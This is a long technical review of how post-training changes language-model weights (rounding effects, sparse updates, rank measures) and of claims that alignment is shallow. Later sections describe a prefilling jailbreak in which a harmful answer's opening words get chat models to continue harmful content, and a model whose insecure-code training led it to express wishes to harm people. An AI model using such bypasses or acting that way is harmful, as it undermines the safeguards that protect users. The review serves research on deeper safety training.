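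Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, show that an apparent benefit of an optimizer can depend on its step size. They trained Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. With one training algorithm, a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached a late success rate of 55% with Muon, compared with 29% with AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. But Muon's steps were 3.53 times larger, and the gain disappeared when they were scaled down to AdamW's size. AdamW could not use larger steps to get the same gain, because it lost nearly all of its success at learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and above. Muon's advantage in this setting was that it stayed stable with larger steps, so a developer who switches to it for that reason may also change the model's weights more.

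## Sparse weight changes and number rounding

After reinforcement learning, a large share of a model's weights often have exactly the values they started with. Much of this effect comes from the number format in which developers store weights, because rounding hides small changes. The unchanged values are therefore not strong evidence that training barely changed the model. Most training setups keep the small changes in a more precise copy of the weights, so rounding only delays when they appear. Without such a copy, the changes are lost.

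### How many weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after training with seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. They found that this training changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters, while supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%.

The paper counts a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 10⁻⁵. An appendix repeats the count with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, which is small enough to detect almost any change in a stored value. In the table, KTO is a preference method that doesn't need paired responses, and PRIME is a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps.

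| Model and algorithm | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Eurus-2 7B, PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |

For some models, the number of weights counted as changed depends heavily on the tolerance. PPO changed a fifth of the Mistral model's weights by the looser count and nearly half by the stricter one. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which is not in the appendix, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged at the looser tolerance after more than 8,000 steps.

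The changes were spread fairly evenly over nearly all the weight matrices, and only the normalization layers hardly changed. On average, their rank was more than 99% of the maximum. A sparse change can have full rank. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with nonzero entries all along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has full rank, although 99.98% of its entries are zero. As with AdamW's changes earlier, a change can have a high rank by this count and still have a low stable rank.

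Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text the model was already likely to write. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar responses left only about 7% unchanged. These comparisons rely partly on released models, so the learning rate and length of training may have differed as well as the data. Neither a KL penalty nor gradient clipping, which caps the length of the gradient, explained the sparsity. In GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with a KL penalty and 68.8% without one.

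They also repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The restricted runs scored slightly higher. On MATH-500, for example, the restricted PRIME run scored 72.2%, compared with 69.8% for the original. Every final weight was within 10⁻⁴ of its value in the original run. However, at the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a weight needs about 200 steps in the same direction to move that far, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

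### How rounding hides an update

The bf16 format has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. Between 1/64 and 1/32, which includes 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. A change of less than half that, about 0.00006, is lost when the program rounds the weight to the nearest value. The spacing doubles at each power of two, so larger weights need larger changes to end up at a different value after rounding.

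In standard mixed-precision training, the optimizer updates a 32-bit master copy of the weights, and each forward pass uses those weights rounded to bf16. Suppose a weight starts at 0.02002 and Adam, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a consistent gradient, adds about 10⁻⁶ at each step.

| Steps | 32-bit master copy | Master copy rounded to bf16 | Weight kept only in bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020020 | 0.02002 | 0.02002 |
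| 61 | 0.020081 | 0.02002 | 0.02002 |
| 62 | 0.020082 | 0.02014 | 0.02002 |
| 100 | 0.020120 | 0.02014 | 0.02002 |

The rounded copy stays the same through 61 updates and then jumps. A weight kept only in bf16 never moves, because the program rounds away each update before adding the next.

Real updates also partly cancel. If their signs were random, 1,000 steps would typically move this weight by 0.00003, and about 95% of such weights would still round to their starting value. An unchanged weight may therefore have received a thousand updates. In GRPO runs on five models, Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet each step left about 99% of the bf16 values unchanged. This is evidence against the suggestion by Mukherjee and colleagues that training leaves most parameters untouched.

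### An exact count

A fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ can miss changes to small bf16 weights. Below about 0.002 in magnitude, neighbouring bf16 values are less than 10⁻⁵ apart, so a weight can change its stored value and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* uses a relative tolerance so small that a weight counts as unchanged only if its bf16 values before and after training are identical.

By this count, SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged, compared with the 36% to 92% given earlier for reinforcement learning. In Klear-Reasoner, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with both methods, SFT left 0.6% of the weights unchanged, and the reinforcement learning that followed left 69.5% unchanged. Reinforcement learning therefore does leave more weights unchanged than SFT, but its range is wider than the earlier headline suggests.

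Most of the sparsity disappeared when the researchers raised the learning rate. Shenfeld and colleagues had also found that it largely disappeared when they trained in 32-bit precision. A small learning rate and a coarse number format can therefore explain why so many weights look unchanged, though not necessarily why particular weights change.

The changed weights tended to be in the same places in five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting point with different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights changed in either model of a pair were changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. Rounding should produce some of this overlap by itself, since all five runs started with the same small, easily changed weights. But the changes also formed stripes along rows and columns, so *The Path Not Taken* attributes the pattern to a bias that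 the pretrained weights impose on training.

### A three-stage explanation

The proposed explanation has three stages, which the paper calls gates. The first is a limit on how far one update moves the policy. The earlier approximation KL ≈ ½ · δᵀFδ turns this into a limit on the weight change δ. If the update's KL is at most K, and the Fisher matrix F has a curvature of at least μ in every direction the update uses, then

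‖δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

approximately. A KL penalty can supply the limit K, and when there is no penalty, PPO-style clipping gives a similar limit for small steps. Either way, the limit applies to each step separately.

In the second stage, the curvature of the pretrained model influences the direction of the update. With a KL budget of 0.005, an update can move 0.1 along a direction with curvature 1, but only 0.01 along one with curvature 100. The claim is that a pretrained matrix is most sharply curved along its dominant directions, those with the largest singular values, and that reinforcement learning therefore moves the weights along other directions. A small update also changes each singular value by at most the update's own largest singular value, and it rotates the dominant directions only slightly unless the gap between singular values is narrow.

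Rounding is the last stage. It hides the many small changes to weights that training has only a weak tendency to move, so a broad but uneven change looks sparse.

The first two stages are less well supported than the third. A KL budget allows longer moves in flat directions, but that doesn't mean the reward pushes the weights that way. The results about singular values hold for any sufficiently small update, including one from SFT.

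Measuring curvature directly in a large model would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used "principal weights" as a stand-in, meaning the positions with the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the matrix. Reinforcement learning changed fewer principal weights, and more of the smallest weights, than expected by chance. That fits the theory, but principal weights probably tend to be large, and rounding hides more changes in large weights regardless of curvature.

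In the most direct test, the researchers rotated the coordinates inside attention heads in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base and also shuffled the heads in one of those layers. Both operations alter the weights without changing what the network computes. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The overlap was at chance level in the two altered layers but stayed high in the untouched ones.

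This shows that the pattern depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged, not just on the data and algorithm. It doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, because shuffling and rotation also change other things. Shuffling moves each head to a new position, so a comparison by position would show less overlap even if training changed the same heads. Rotation changes the sizes of individual weights, which changes their rounding thresholds.

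A freezing experiment also leaves it unclear whether curvature or rounding explains the result. Training only the most principal half of the weights gave the slowest progress. Training about 70% of the weights, chosen because they were small or not principal, closely followed ordinary training. Repeating both experiments with 32-bit weights in every forward pass would help separate the effects of curvature and rounding.

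### Updates that do not reach the deployed model

Reinforcement learning systems usually generate responses with a bf16 copy of the model, so rounding also affects the data the model trains on. In *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) compared bf16 with fp16, a 16-bit format whose values are eight times closer together but cover a smaller range. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose weights had a median size of 0.025. After four steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 98.84% of the weights still had their starting values in bf16, compared with 90.79% in fp16.

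The bf16 run needed more training to reach the same reward. Runs in simulated formats with one, two and three extra bits of precision learned progressively faster, which supports rounding as a cause. On competition mathematics, however, the bf16 runs usually caught up later, so rounding mostly delayed learning in this experiment.

Doubling the learning rate made bf16 as fast as fp16, but at high rewards the model drifted about 1.5 times as far in KL. Stochastic rounding matched fp16's speed without that extra drift. It rounds each weight up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to the 32-bit value. A weight a quarter of the way from one bf16 value to the next rounds up a quarter of the time, so even a tiny update has some effect on average.

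*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) measured the delay. In Qwen3-1.7B, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the deployed weights changed at each step, and the model generating responses was 50 to 150 steps behind the optimizer. In one test, a single step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ raised accuracy on 64 logic puzzles from 17% to 84% when the model ran in 32-bit precision. The bf16 copy was still at 19% after three steps.

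The master copy can also get worse without anyone noticing. After 99 steps of training on code, the deployed model solved 59.8% of the problems in HumanEval+, while its master copy solved 9.1%. Five of nine runs with ordinary rounding had a gap of at least 12 points between the two at some checkpoint, and two still had one at the end. This is probably because the reward is computed only from the rounded model's responses, so training cannot correct harmful changes that rounding hides. Converting the master copy to fp16 later may expose these changes. In another evaluation, the same master copy scored 58.5% in bf16 and 16.5% in fp16.

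Rounding does restrain the deployed model in these cases, and the restraint sometimes helps. On a task about list functions, the model trained with ordinary rounding reached 66.8%. The one trained with stochastic rounding reached 52.3%, having switched to giving answers without reasoning. Gao and Gao recovered the benefit by deploying a running average of the master weights, which reached about 71%. But ordinary rounding did worse overall. Across 25 matched pairs of runs, their method of unbiased rounding scored more than a point higher in 18 and more than a point lower in one. On another kind of logic puzzle, runs with ordinary rounding peaked at 57% and then fell to 33%.

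Rounding can similarly hide a loss of control over response length. Chen, Yao and Kong (2026), in *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B to match a larger teacher for four updates. In bf16, the trained models generally scored a few points higher on mathematics and still finished most of their answers. When the researchers ran some of the models from a later experiment in 32-bit precision, responses often reached the length limit. With longer training, the problem also appeared in bf16, where the share of responses reaching the limit rose from about 8% after four updates to more than a third after eight.

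### Training without a 32-bit copy

Rounding does limit weight change when the program keeps no precise master copy of the weights. In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) found this arrangement in default or documented recipes for nine of 12 open codebases for robot-control models. Four of the nine applied it to full weight matrices. The other five used it for LoRA adapters, at learning rates high enough for typical updates to survive rounding.

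Singh then trained two models on demonstrations of a simulated object-handling task. In the runs without a full master copy, at least 79% of the updates to bf16 weights had no effect. The table gives the success rates.

| Model and learning rate | Most weights only in bf16 | With a 32-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, 10⁻⁴ (default) | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA, 10⁻⁵ | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5, 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% |
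| π0.5, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1% | 80.9% |

The problem was hard to detect from the loss. For π0.5 at the lower rate, the loss fell to 0.25 without the copy and 0.19 with it, while success differed by 76 points. The gaps in success were smaller at the default rates, and SmolVLA's shrank to 4.2 points when the robot revised its plan more often.

These runs used supervised learning, but the same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning, where learning rates are usually even lower. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, if no step is larger than that, only weights smaller than about 0.0005 could change. Larger weights would stay the same even after many steps in the same direction, because rounding discards each update completely.

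### The pattern in on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation works like the self-distillation described earlier, except that the teacher is a separate, stronger model. The student trains on its own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, and gets a training signal on every token, as in SFT. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods on Qwen3-8B. SFT from the base model left 8.1% of the weights unchanged in bf16. Starting from that SFT model, distillation left 51.6% unchanged and RLVR left 77.2% unchanged. Other distillation runs, with different teachers, students and data, left 49% to 57% unchanged.

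Shen and colleagues explain the middle position with a looser version of the three-stage account. RLVR applies one reward to a whole response, while a teacher gives a separate signal for each token. The updates are larger and point in more varied directions, so more of them pass the rounding threshold. Their figures for the 30% of weights that were smallest at the start imply the following rough shares:

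| Training method | Changed among the smallest 30% of weights | Changed among the other 70% |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99% | 90% |
| On-policy distillation | 83% | 31% |
| RLVR | 68% | 11% |

Rounding would produce this kind of graded pattern. The stored values of small weights change under all three methods, but those of larger weights change only when the updates are large or persistent. The table is therefore weak evidence that RLVR leaves large weights unchanged for a reason other than rounding.

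Other measurements don't depend on rounding in the same way. Distillation produced a much larger total weight change than RLVR, yet both ended with a similar stable rank. The directions that dominated distillation's final weight change also emerged early in training. Restricting later training to a 16-dimensional subspace found early on left distillation's performance unchanged but hurt SFT's. Using responses from an older policy did not alter the rank pattern, but mixing in the RLVR objective did. So the training objective seems to have shaped these directions more than the age of the policy that generated the responses did.

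### Sparsity and behaviour

The share of unchanged weights is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, partly because it omits the size of each change. If all the weights in a matrix are near 0.02 in size and only a fifth of them move, by one bf16 step each, the relative weight change is about 0.27%, which is more than the well-aimed change in the earlier refusal example.

The experiments support the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning turned a base model into the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero while leaving 86% of its weights unchanged, by the looser count. SGD reaches about the same accuracy as AdamW while changing far fewer weights. In the logic-puzzle test, the most extreme case, a single step changed almost none of the bf16 weights but greatly changed the results in 32-bit precision.

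Sparsity can still help reduce data transfer. Miahi and Belilovsky sent only the changed bf16 values from a trainer to the machines generating responses, which cut each transfer for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to about 108 megabytes. The receiving machines reconstructed the bf16 weights exactly. To measure behavioural drift, however, developers need to compare the models' outputs in the number format they will use for deployment.

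## What it means for alignment training to be shallow

Researchers often describe alignment training as shallow or superficial, but the words can refer to four different claims:

- Training changes the weights very little.
- It changes the outputs mainly at the first few tokens of a response.
- It selects abilities that the base model already had and builds no new ones.
- A little further training can undo it.

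Each claim on the list can be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence. People treat them as one claim because, if alignment training only switches a model to a new style, the change should be small, happen at the start of a response and be easy to reverse. Zhou and colleagues proposed a version of this idea in 2023, the superficial alignment hypothesis. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, summarizes it as the view that alignment mostly teaches a model which style to answer in.

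### How far released models move

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compares eight instruct models with their base models. The table gives the relative Frobenius norm of the weight change, averaged over each model's transformer blocks.

| Model | Average relative weight change |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.015 |
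| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.045 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.049 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.110 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.156 |

The largest change is 26 times the smallest, so no single figure describes how far post-training moves a model. All eight changes are still small compared with the effect of continued pretraining. Versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba trained further on large amounts of code or mathematics differ from their base models by 0.3 or more.

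Wang also took five instruct models, moved one block at a time toward its base version, and measured the loss on Wikipedia text. In four of the five, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, moving a block never raised the loss by more than 0.0062 nats. In Llama 3.2 1B, which had moved furthest from its base model, moving the last block raised the loss by up to 2.76 nats. Models that moved little in training therefore stay compatible with their base models, at least for predicting Wikipedia text. The test doesn't measure how well the altered models still behave as assistants.

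It is less clear why some models moved so much more than others. Wang suggests that Llama 3.2 went through heavier RLHF, but warns that the models also differ in architecture and data. Results from models with published intermediate stages make RLHF an unlikely cause. In OLMo 2 1B, Altaf found that SFT changed the weights by 9.8% of their size, while DPO and reinforcement learning each changed them by less than 0.5%. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) found the same imbalance in every sequence of SFT and reinforcement learning they examined, with the reinforcement learning stage's change between 0.4% and 17% of the size of the total change. This is expected given the usual learning rates at each stage. A longer SFT stage, or one with a higher learning rate, could explain Llama 3.2's figures at least as well as heavier RLHF.

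Choosing the right pair of models to compare can be difficult. Altaf found that the released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B has a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of the base model, so the two don't share an initialization. The SFT model appears to have started from a checkpoint on a separate branch, with which it has a cosine similarity of 0.995. Using the wrong base model would have been easy to miss with a measure of rank, because the stable rank of the difference, as a share of the maximum, was 0.077 for the unrelated pair and 0.080 for the real one.

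### The same distance in a random direction

To test whether a weight change of a few percent is harmless, Altaf measured the difference between the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-0.6B and added random noise of the same size to each of the base model's attention and feed-forward matrices. The table shows the effect on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% |
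| Base plus random noise, two draws | 4.1%, 4.8% |
| Base plus a change with the real singular values but random directions | 5.8% |
| Base plus the real change (the instruct model) | 64.5% |

Random noise as large as the change post-training made to the weights destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic. The ability survived post-training because that change was in a suitable direction. The noise also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 18.1 to 33.1. Perplexity averages over tokens throughout a text, so a small change in the weights can affect every part of a response, not only its opening.

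Altaf ran this test in response to Wu and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that post-training is superficial because it hardly changes the effective rank of the weight matrices. Effective rank counts the directions a matrix uses, giving more weight to the stronger ones. In Qwen3-0.6B, post-training changed effective rank by 0.13%, and the noise that ruined the model changed it by 0.5%. Since effective rank barely changes even when the model breaks, a small change in it cannot show that post-training was superficial.

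Measures of the weight change itself need the same comparison with noise. When Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, the change had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, so its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of random noise. By another measure, the change looked almost as diffuse as noise, with 97% of its singular values at least a hundredth of the largest one, compared with 99.6% for noise.

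We can also infer very little from these measures about what a model learned. Altaf trained one model with DPO on real preferences and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped in a random half. On new pairs, the first model preferred the better response 65% of the time and the second 51%, which is about chance. Yet the stable ranks of the two changes were 0.053 and 0.055, and their main directions overlapped about as much as those of two runs on real preferences. Training on plain text with its word order scrambled produced the most concentrated change of all. The DPO comparison covers one small model with fairly weak preference training, so stronger training might produce a clearer difference.

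A larger weight change is not always better. When Altaf shrank Qwen3-0.6B's post-training change to about three-quarters of its size, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.3% to 65.8%. Accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 25.9% to 22.9%, though that drop could be chance. Across Wang's eight models, larger weight changes did go with larger gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.82. But this is weak evidence, because there were only eight models and their training recipes differed.

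### Unchanged singular values

Qi, Tang and Zhu looked for the useful part of the weight change in 12 training sequences, using models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They first compared each matrix's singular values before and after training. The cosine similarity between the two lists was above 0.9999 at every stage, even where the weights had changed a lot.

The matrices could have singular values this similar and still do something different from before. The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (2, 0) both have singular values 2 and 1, but the second swaps the two outputs of the first, and the relative change from the first matrix to the second is 141%. Cosine similarity also ignores uniform scaling, so it would still be exactly 1 if every singular value doubled.

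To find out which kind of change matters, Qi, Tang and Zhu rewrote each weight change in terms of the pretrained matrix's own singular directions. If the pretrained matrix is U₀Σ₀V₀ᵀ, they computed

P = U₀ᵀ · ΔW · V₀

The pretrained matrix maps each of its input directions to one output direction. The diagonal entries of P strengthen or weaken those links, and the other entries link input directions to different output directions. If the matrix is not square, part of ΔW can also lie outside P, in directions the pretrained matrix did not use.

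They then rebuilt the models without the diagonal part and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 stages that brought a real improvement, the rebuilt model scored within 4.3 points of the full one. The exception, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points. Its responses kept revisiting earlier reasoning without reaching an answer, and used the word "Wait" an average of 172 times each, up from 46.

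The result in 24 out of 25 stages is weaker evidence than it appears for the usual reading, that post-training rewires a model's existing features without changing their strength. In most stages, the diagonal part of the change, which represents changes in strength, made up about 1% or less of the change's squared size, and removing a random part of the same size did no more harm than removing the diagonal part. Only two stages had a diagonal part large enough for a meaningful test. In one, removing it lowered the score by 4.3 points, compared with 15.2 for a random part of the same size. In the other, the imitation of DeepSeek-R1, the diagonal part clearly mattered.

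### Changes at the start of a response

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safeguards. At every position in the answer, they gave each chat model and its base model the text so far and measured the KL divergence of the chat model's next-token distribution from the base model's. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

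At the first token, the chat model is about to refuse and the base model is not, so their predictions differ greatly. By the twentieth token, both models are continuing the same 19 tokens of a harmful answer. A low KL divergence there means the chat model would continue the answer much as the base model would.

Suppose that training raises the probability of a refusal at the first token from 1% to 99% and changes nothing else. The reverse KL is 4.5 nats, all of it at the first token, however long the response is. In normal use the model refuses almost every time. But if someone supplies the first few words of a compliant answer, the model continues exactly as it would have before training.

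Real chat models came fairly close to this. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%. The opening words also strongly affected the base models. With no required opening, the base version of Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests. When its response had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to make them start one.

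The result is narrower than "a few tokens deep" suggests. Qi and colleagues measured KL along answers that the chat models would hardly ever write, whereas an ordinary reverse KL averages over the trained model's own responses. Their test shows whether a model would recover from a bad start, but it doesn't show that post-training leaves the later parts of a helpful answer unchanged.

A model can learn to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training text began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers to preserve its other behaviour. KL divergence from the base model rose sharply at later positions. The rate of harmful responses fell to 2.8% when the model was supplied with five tokens of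 a harmful answer and 4.5% when it was supplied with 40, while the win rate on general instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The original model's predictions at later positions could therefore have moved further from the base model's, but its training gave no incentive to change them.

### Why later tokens change less

Qi and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to the training data. People who write example responses do not start to help with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning seldom corrects this, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely rewarded for refusing after one.

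Lyu, Cai and colleagues proposed another reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (June 2026). They argue that later tokens provide little training signal even when they are in the data. SFT raises the score of a demonstrated token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 1%, then 1 − p is 0.99. Once the refusal is under way, the base model may give the next word a probability of 99%, so 1 − p is only 0.01.

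The same reasoning applies to DPO, which does train on harmful responses as the rejected half of each pair. The base model can also confidently predict the later tokens of a harmful answer, so these tokens contribute little to the gradient.

Their theorem assumes that beyond some position, the base model gives every next token in the data a probability of at least 1 − ε. The gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions is then smaller than

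C · √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the model's scores depend on its weights. With small gradients, one training step hardly changes the later predictions, so the model is still confident there at the next step. Repeating the argument keeps the later positions close to the base model throughout training.

In practice, the base models are much less confident than this. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to the next token of refusals and harmful answers. The averages rose quickly over the first few positions, but only to around 0.5, so the researchers acknowledge that their assumption holds only in a softer form. With ε at 0.5, the bound equals C. This rules out nothing, because a limit half as large already holds for any model at any position. A token with a probability of 0.5 still gets half the maximum push, and a refusal has many more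 later tokens than opening ones.

The theorem also restricts the learning rate, more tightly as the number of steps grows. In effect, it assumes that the weights do not move far, much as the travel bound does. Weak gradients at later tokens probably explain part of the pattern. The experiment with 256 examples suggests that missing data explains more of it, since predictions at later tokens changed readily once the training text included a reason to change them.

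### Safety training that reaches further

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives safety training more text to change. Sun, Liu and colleagues (*SAVeR²*, November 2026) trained distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 to consider in their reasoning whether a request was harmful. After a short SFT stage on 100 prompts, they used GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.001 for most of the models. A language model graded each response to a harmful request on whether the reasoning assessed the risk, whether every part of the response was harmless, whether the reasoning and the answer agreed, and whether the answer was still useful.

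The trained model's KL from its starting model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and very low throughout responses to general prompts. This is the opposite of the pattern in Llama 2, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the starting model here had already been through post-training. It's also unclear from the analysis whether the responses were harmful answers or the trained model's own. If they were its own, some of the KL would come from its new habit of writing out a safety assessment. A model can have that habit and still fail to recover from a harmful opening.

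A benchmark that scores reasoning and answers separately gives clearer evidence of a deeper change. A seven-billion-parameter model trained by ordinary GRPO, with a single reward for safety, gave safe answers 98.8% of the time but scored only 27.3% on its reasoning. The model that Sun and colleagues trained with four rewards gave safe answers about as often (98.9%) but scored 77.9% on its reasoning, a difference that checking only the final answers would have missed.

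### The persona selection model

A change in the first few tokens can involve more than style. If a model learns to solve chess puzzles and replies with only the best move, its outputs change by just a few tokens, even if it had to learn the game to do so. Such a change therefore doesn't establish whether training selected old abilities or built new ones. For refusals, the experiment with supplied openings is fairly clear evidence that training selected an old ability, since base models could already continue those openings.

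In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (Anthropic, February 2026) extend this answer to the whole character of an AI assistant. They propose that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, and that post-training then elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. They note that the idea is older, but they name it and collect the evidence.

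The theory predicts that training on a response will make the Assistant more like the kind of character who would give that response. This would explain why a model that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into code unasked is probably malicious. If the prompts in the training data ask for insecure code, the same code no longer suggests malice, and the broader change does not appear.

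Training on plain statements can also change the character. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Other evidence comes from the models' internal activations. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break these activations into features, which often have a recognizable meaning. An autoencoder trained on a base model usually still works on the model after post-training. In GPT-4o, a feature that strongly controls the broad misbehaviour also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activations of several models that separates the Assistant from other characters, and it was already present in the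 base models.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. Some features in post-trained models are new, and researchers may find the reused ones easier to interpret, which would make the evidence for the theory look stronger than it is. Post-training could also create goals that belong to no character. For example, if developers reward engagement, the network might learn to switch to whichever character keeps a user talking, even if none of the characters has that aim.

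Some assistants also make mistakes that few people would, such as insisting that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the network portraying a competent character badly. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any inhuman behaviour could count as a bad portrayal.

### The coin-flip test

One of their own experiments shows a change outside the Assistant's part of the conversation. In the prompt, a user offers two tasks and says a coin flip will decide between them. In one version, heads means solving a dice probability problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails means helping to poison a city's water supply, which it strongly dislikes. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it as the user.

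Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues repeated the test with 50 combinations, pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five disliked ones under both assignments of heads and tails. The trained model consistently gave a higher probability to the result that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

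Counting only heads and tails, a shift from even odds to the odds in the dice example has a reverse KL of about 0.63 nats at a single token. Post-training focuses on the Assistant's responses, so this change must have spread from them to the user's text. The test doesn't show why it spread. The network might predict that conversations will turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or it might have acquired a preference of its own that shapes whatever it writes. Marks and colleagues do not think observations like this settle which explanation is right.

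Outside conversations, the model can look almost unchanged by alignment training. Claude Opus 4.6, given a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, continued with the closing lines of a data file in which the request might have appeared. A base model might well do the same. The amount of drift a test finds therefore depends on whether its text looks like a conversation.

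### Can fine-tuning build new abilities?

The strictest form of the selection view treats all fine-tuning as conditioning. The model has a range of hypotheses about who is writing the text, and each training example raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it. The optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has this form, but Marks and colleagues consider the view too strong for real post-training.

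They describe mixed evidence on whether training after pretraining can create new abilities. Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly draws on abilities the model already has. But when Donoway and colleagues fine-tuned small pretrained models on difficult chess puzzles that same year, the models appeared to learn to solve them from scratch. Reinforcement learning can create new abilities in principle, since networks that began with random weights have learned to play chess and Go better than any human without training on human games.

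Training only 13 parameters improves performance in mathematics, which is evidence for selection, but this evidence doesn't extend to every task or to much longer training. Marks and colleagues expect the argument from selection to weaken as developers scale up post-training. They have not yet noticed their theory getting worse at predicting behaviour, even though post-training grew substantially in 2025.

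Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an ability the base model already had. A language model gives every possible answer some probability. If it answers a multiplication problem with a random ten-digit number, it will be right about once in ten billion attempts. Conditioning on success would move the model 23 nats, and in a formal sense would only select from its existing outputs. But a network that gives the right product for new problems has to calculate it, and the random guesses don't show that the base model could do that. It makes more sense to say the base model already had an ability if it succeeds at a practical rate, given a suitable prompt or a reasonable number of attempts.

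### Selection is not the same as easy reversal

Even if alignment training only selects among behaviours the pretrained model already had, it may still be hard to undo, depending largely on the method used. If training has made a behaviour extremely rare, reinforcement learning can hardly bring it back, because the model almost never produces an example to reward. SFT on demonstrations can start restoring it from the first step.

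An ability can also be easy to destroy even if it took a lot of training to build. Qwen3-0.6B learned arithmetic from trillions of tokens of pretraining, but random noise no larger than its post-training change destroyed nearly all of that ability.

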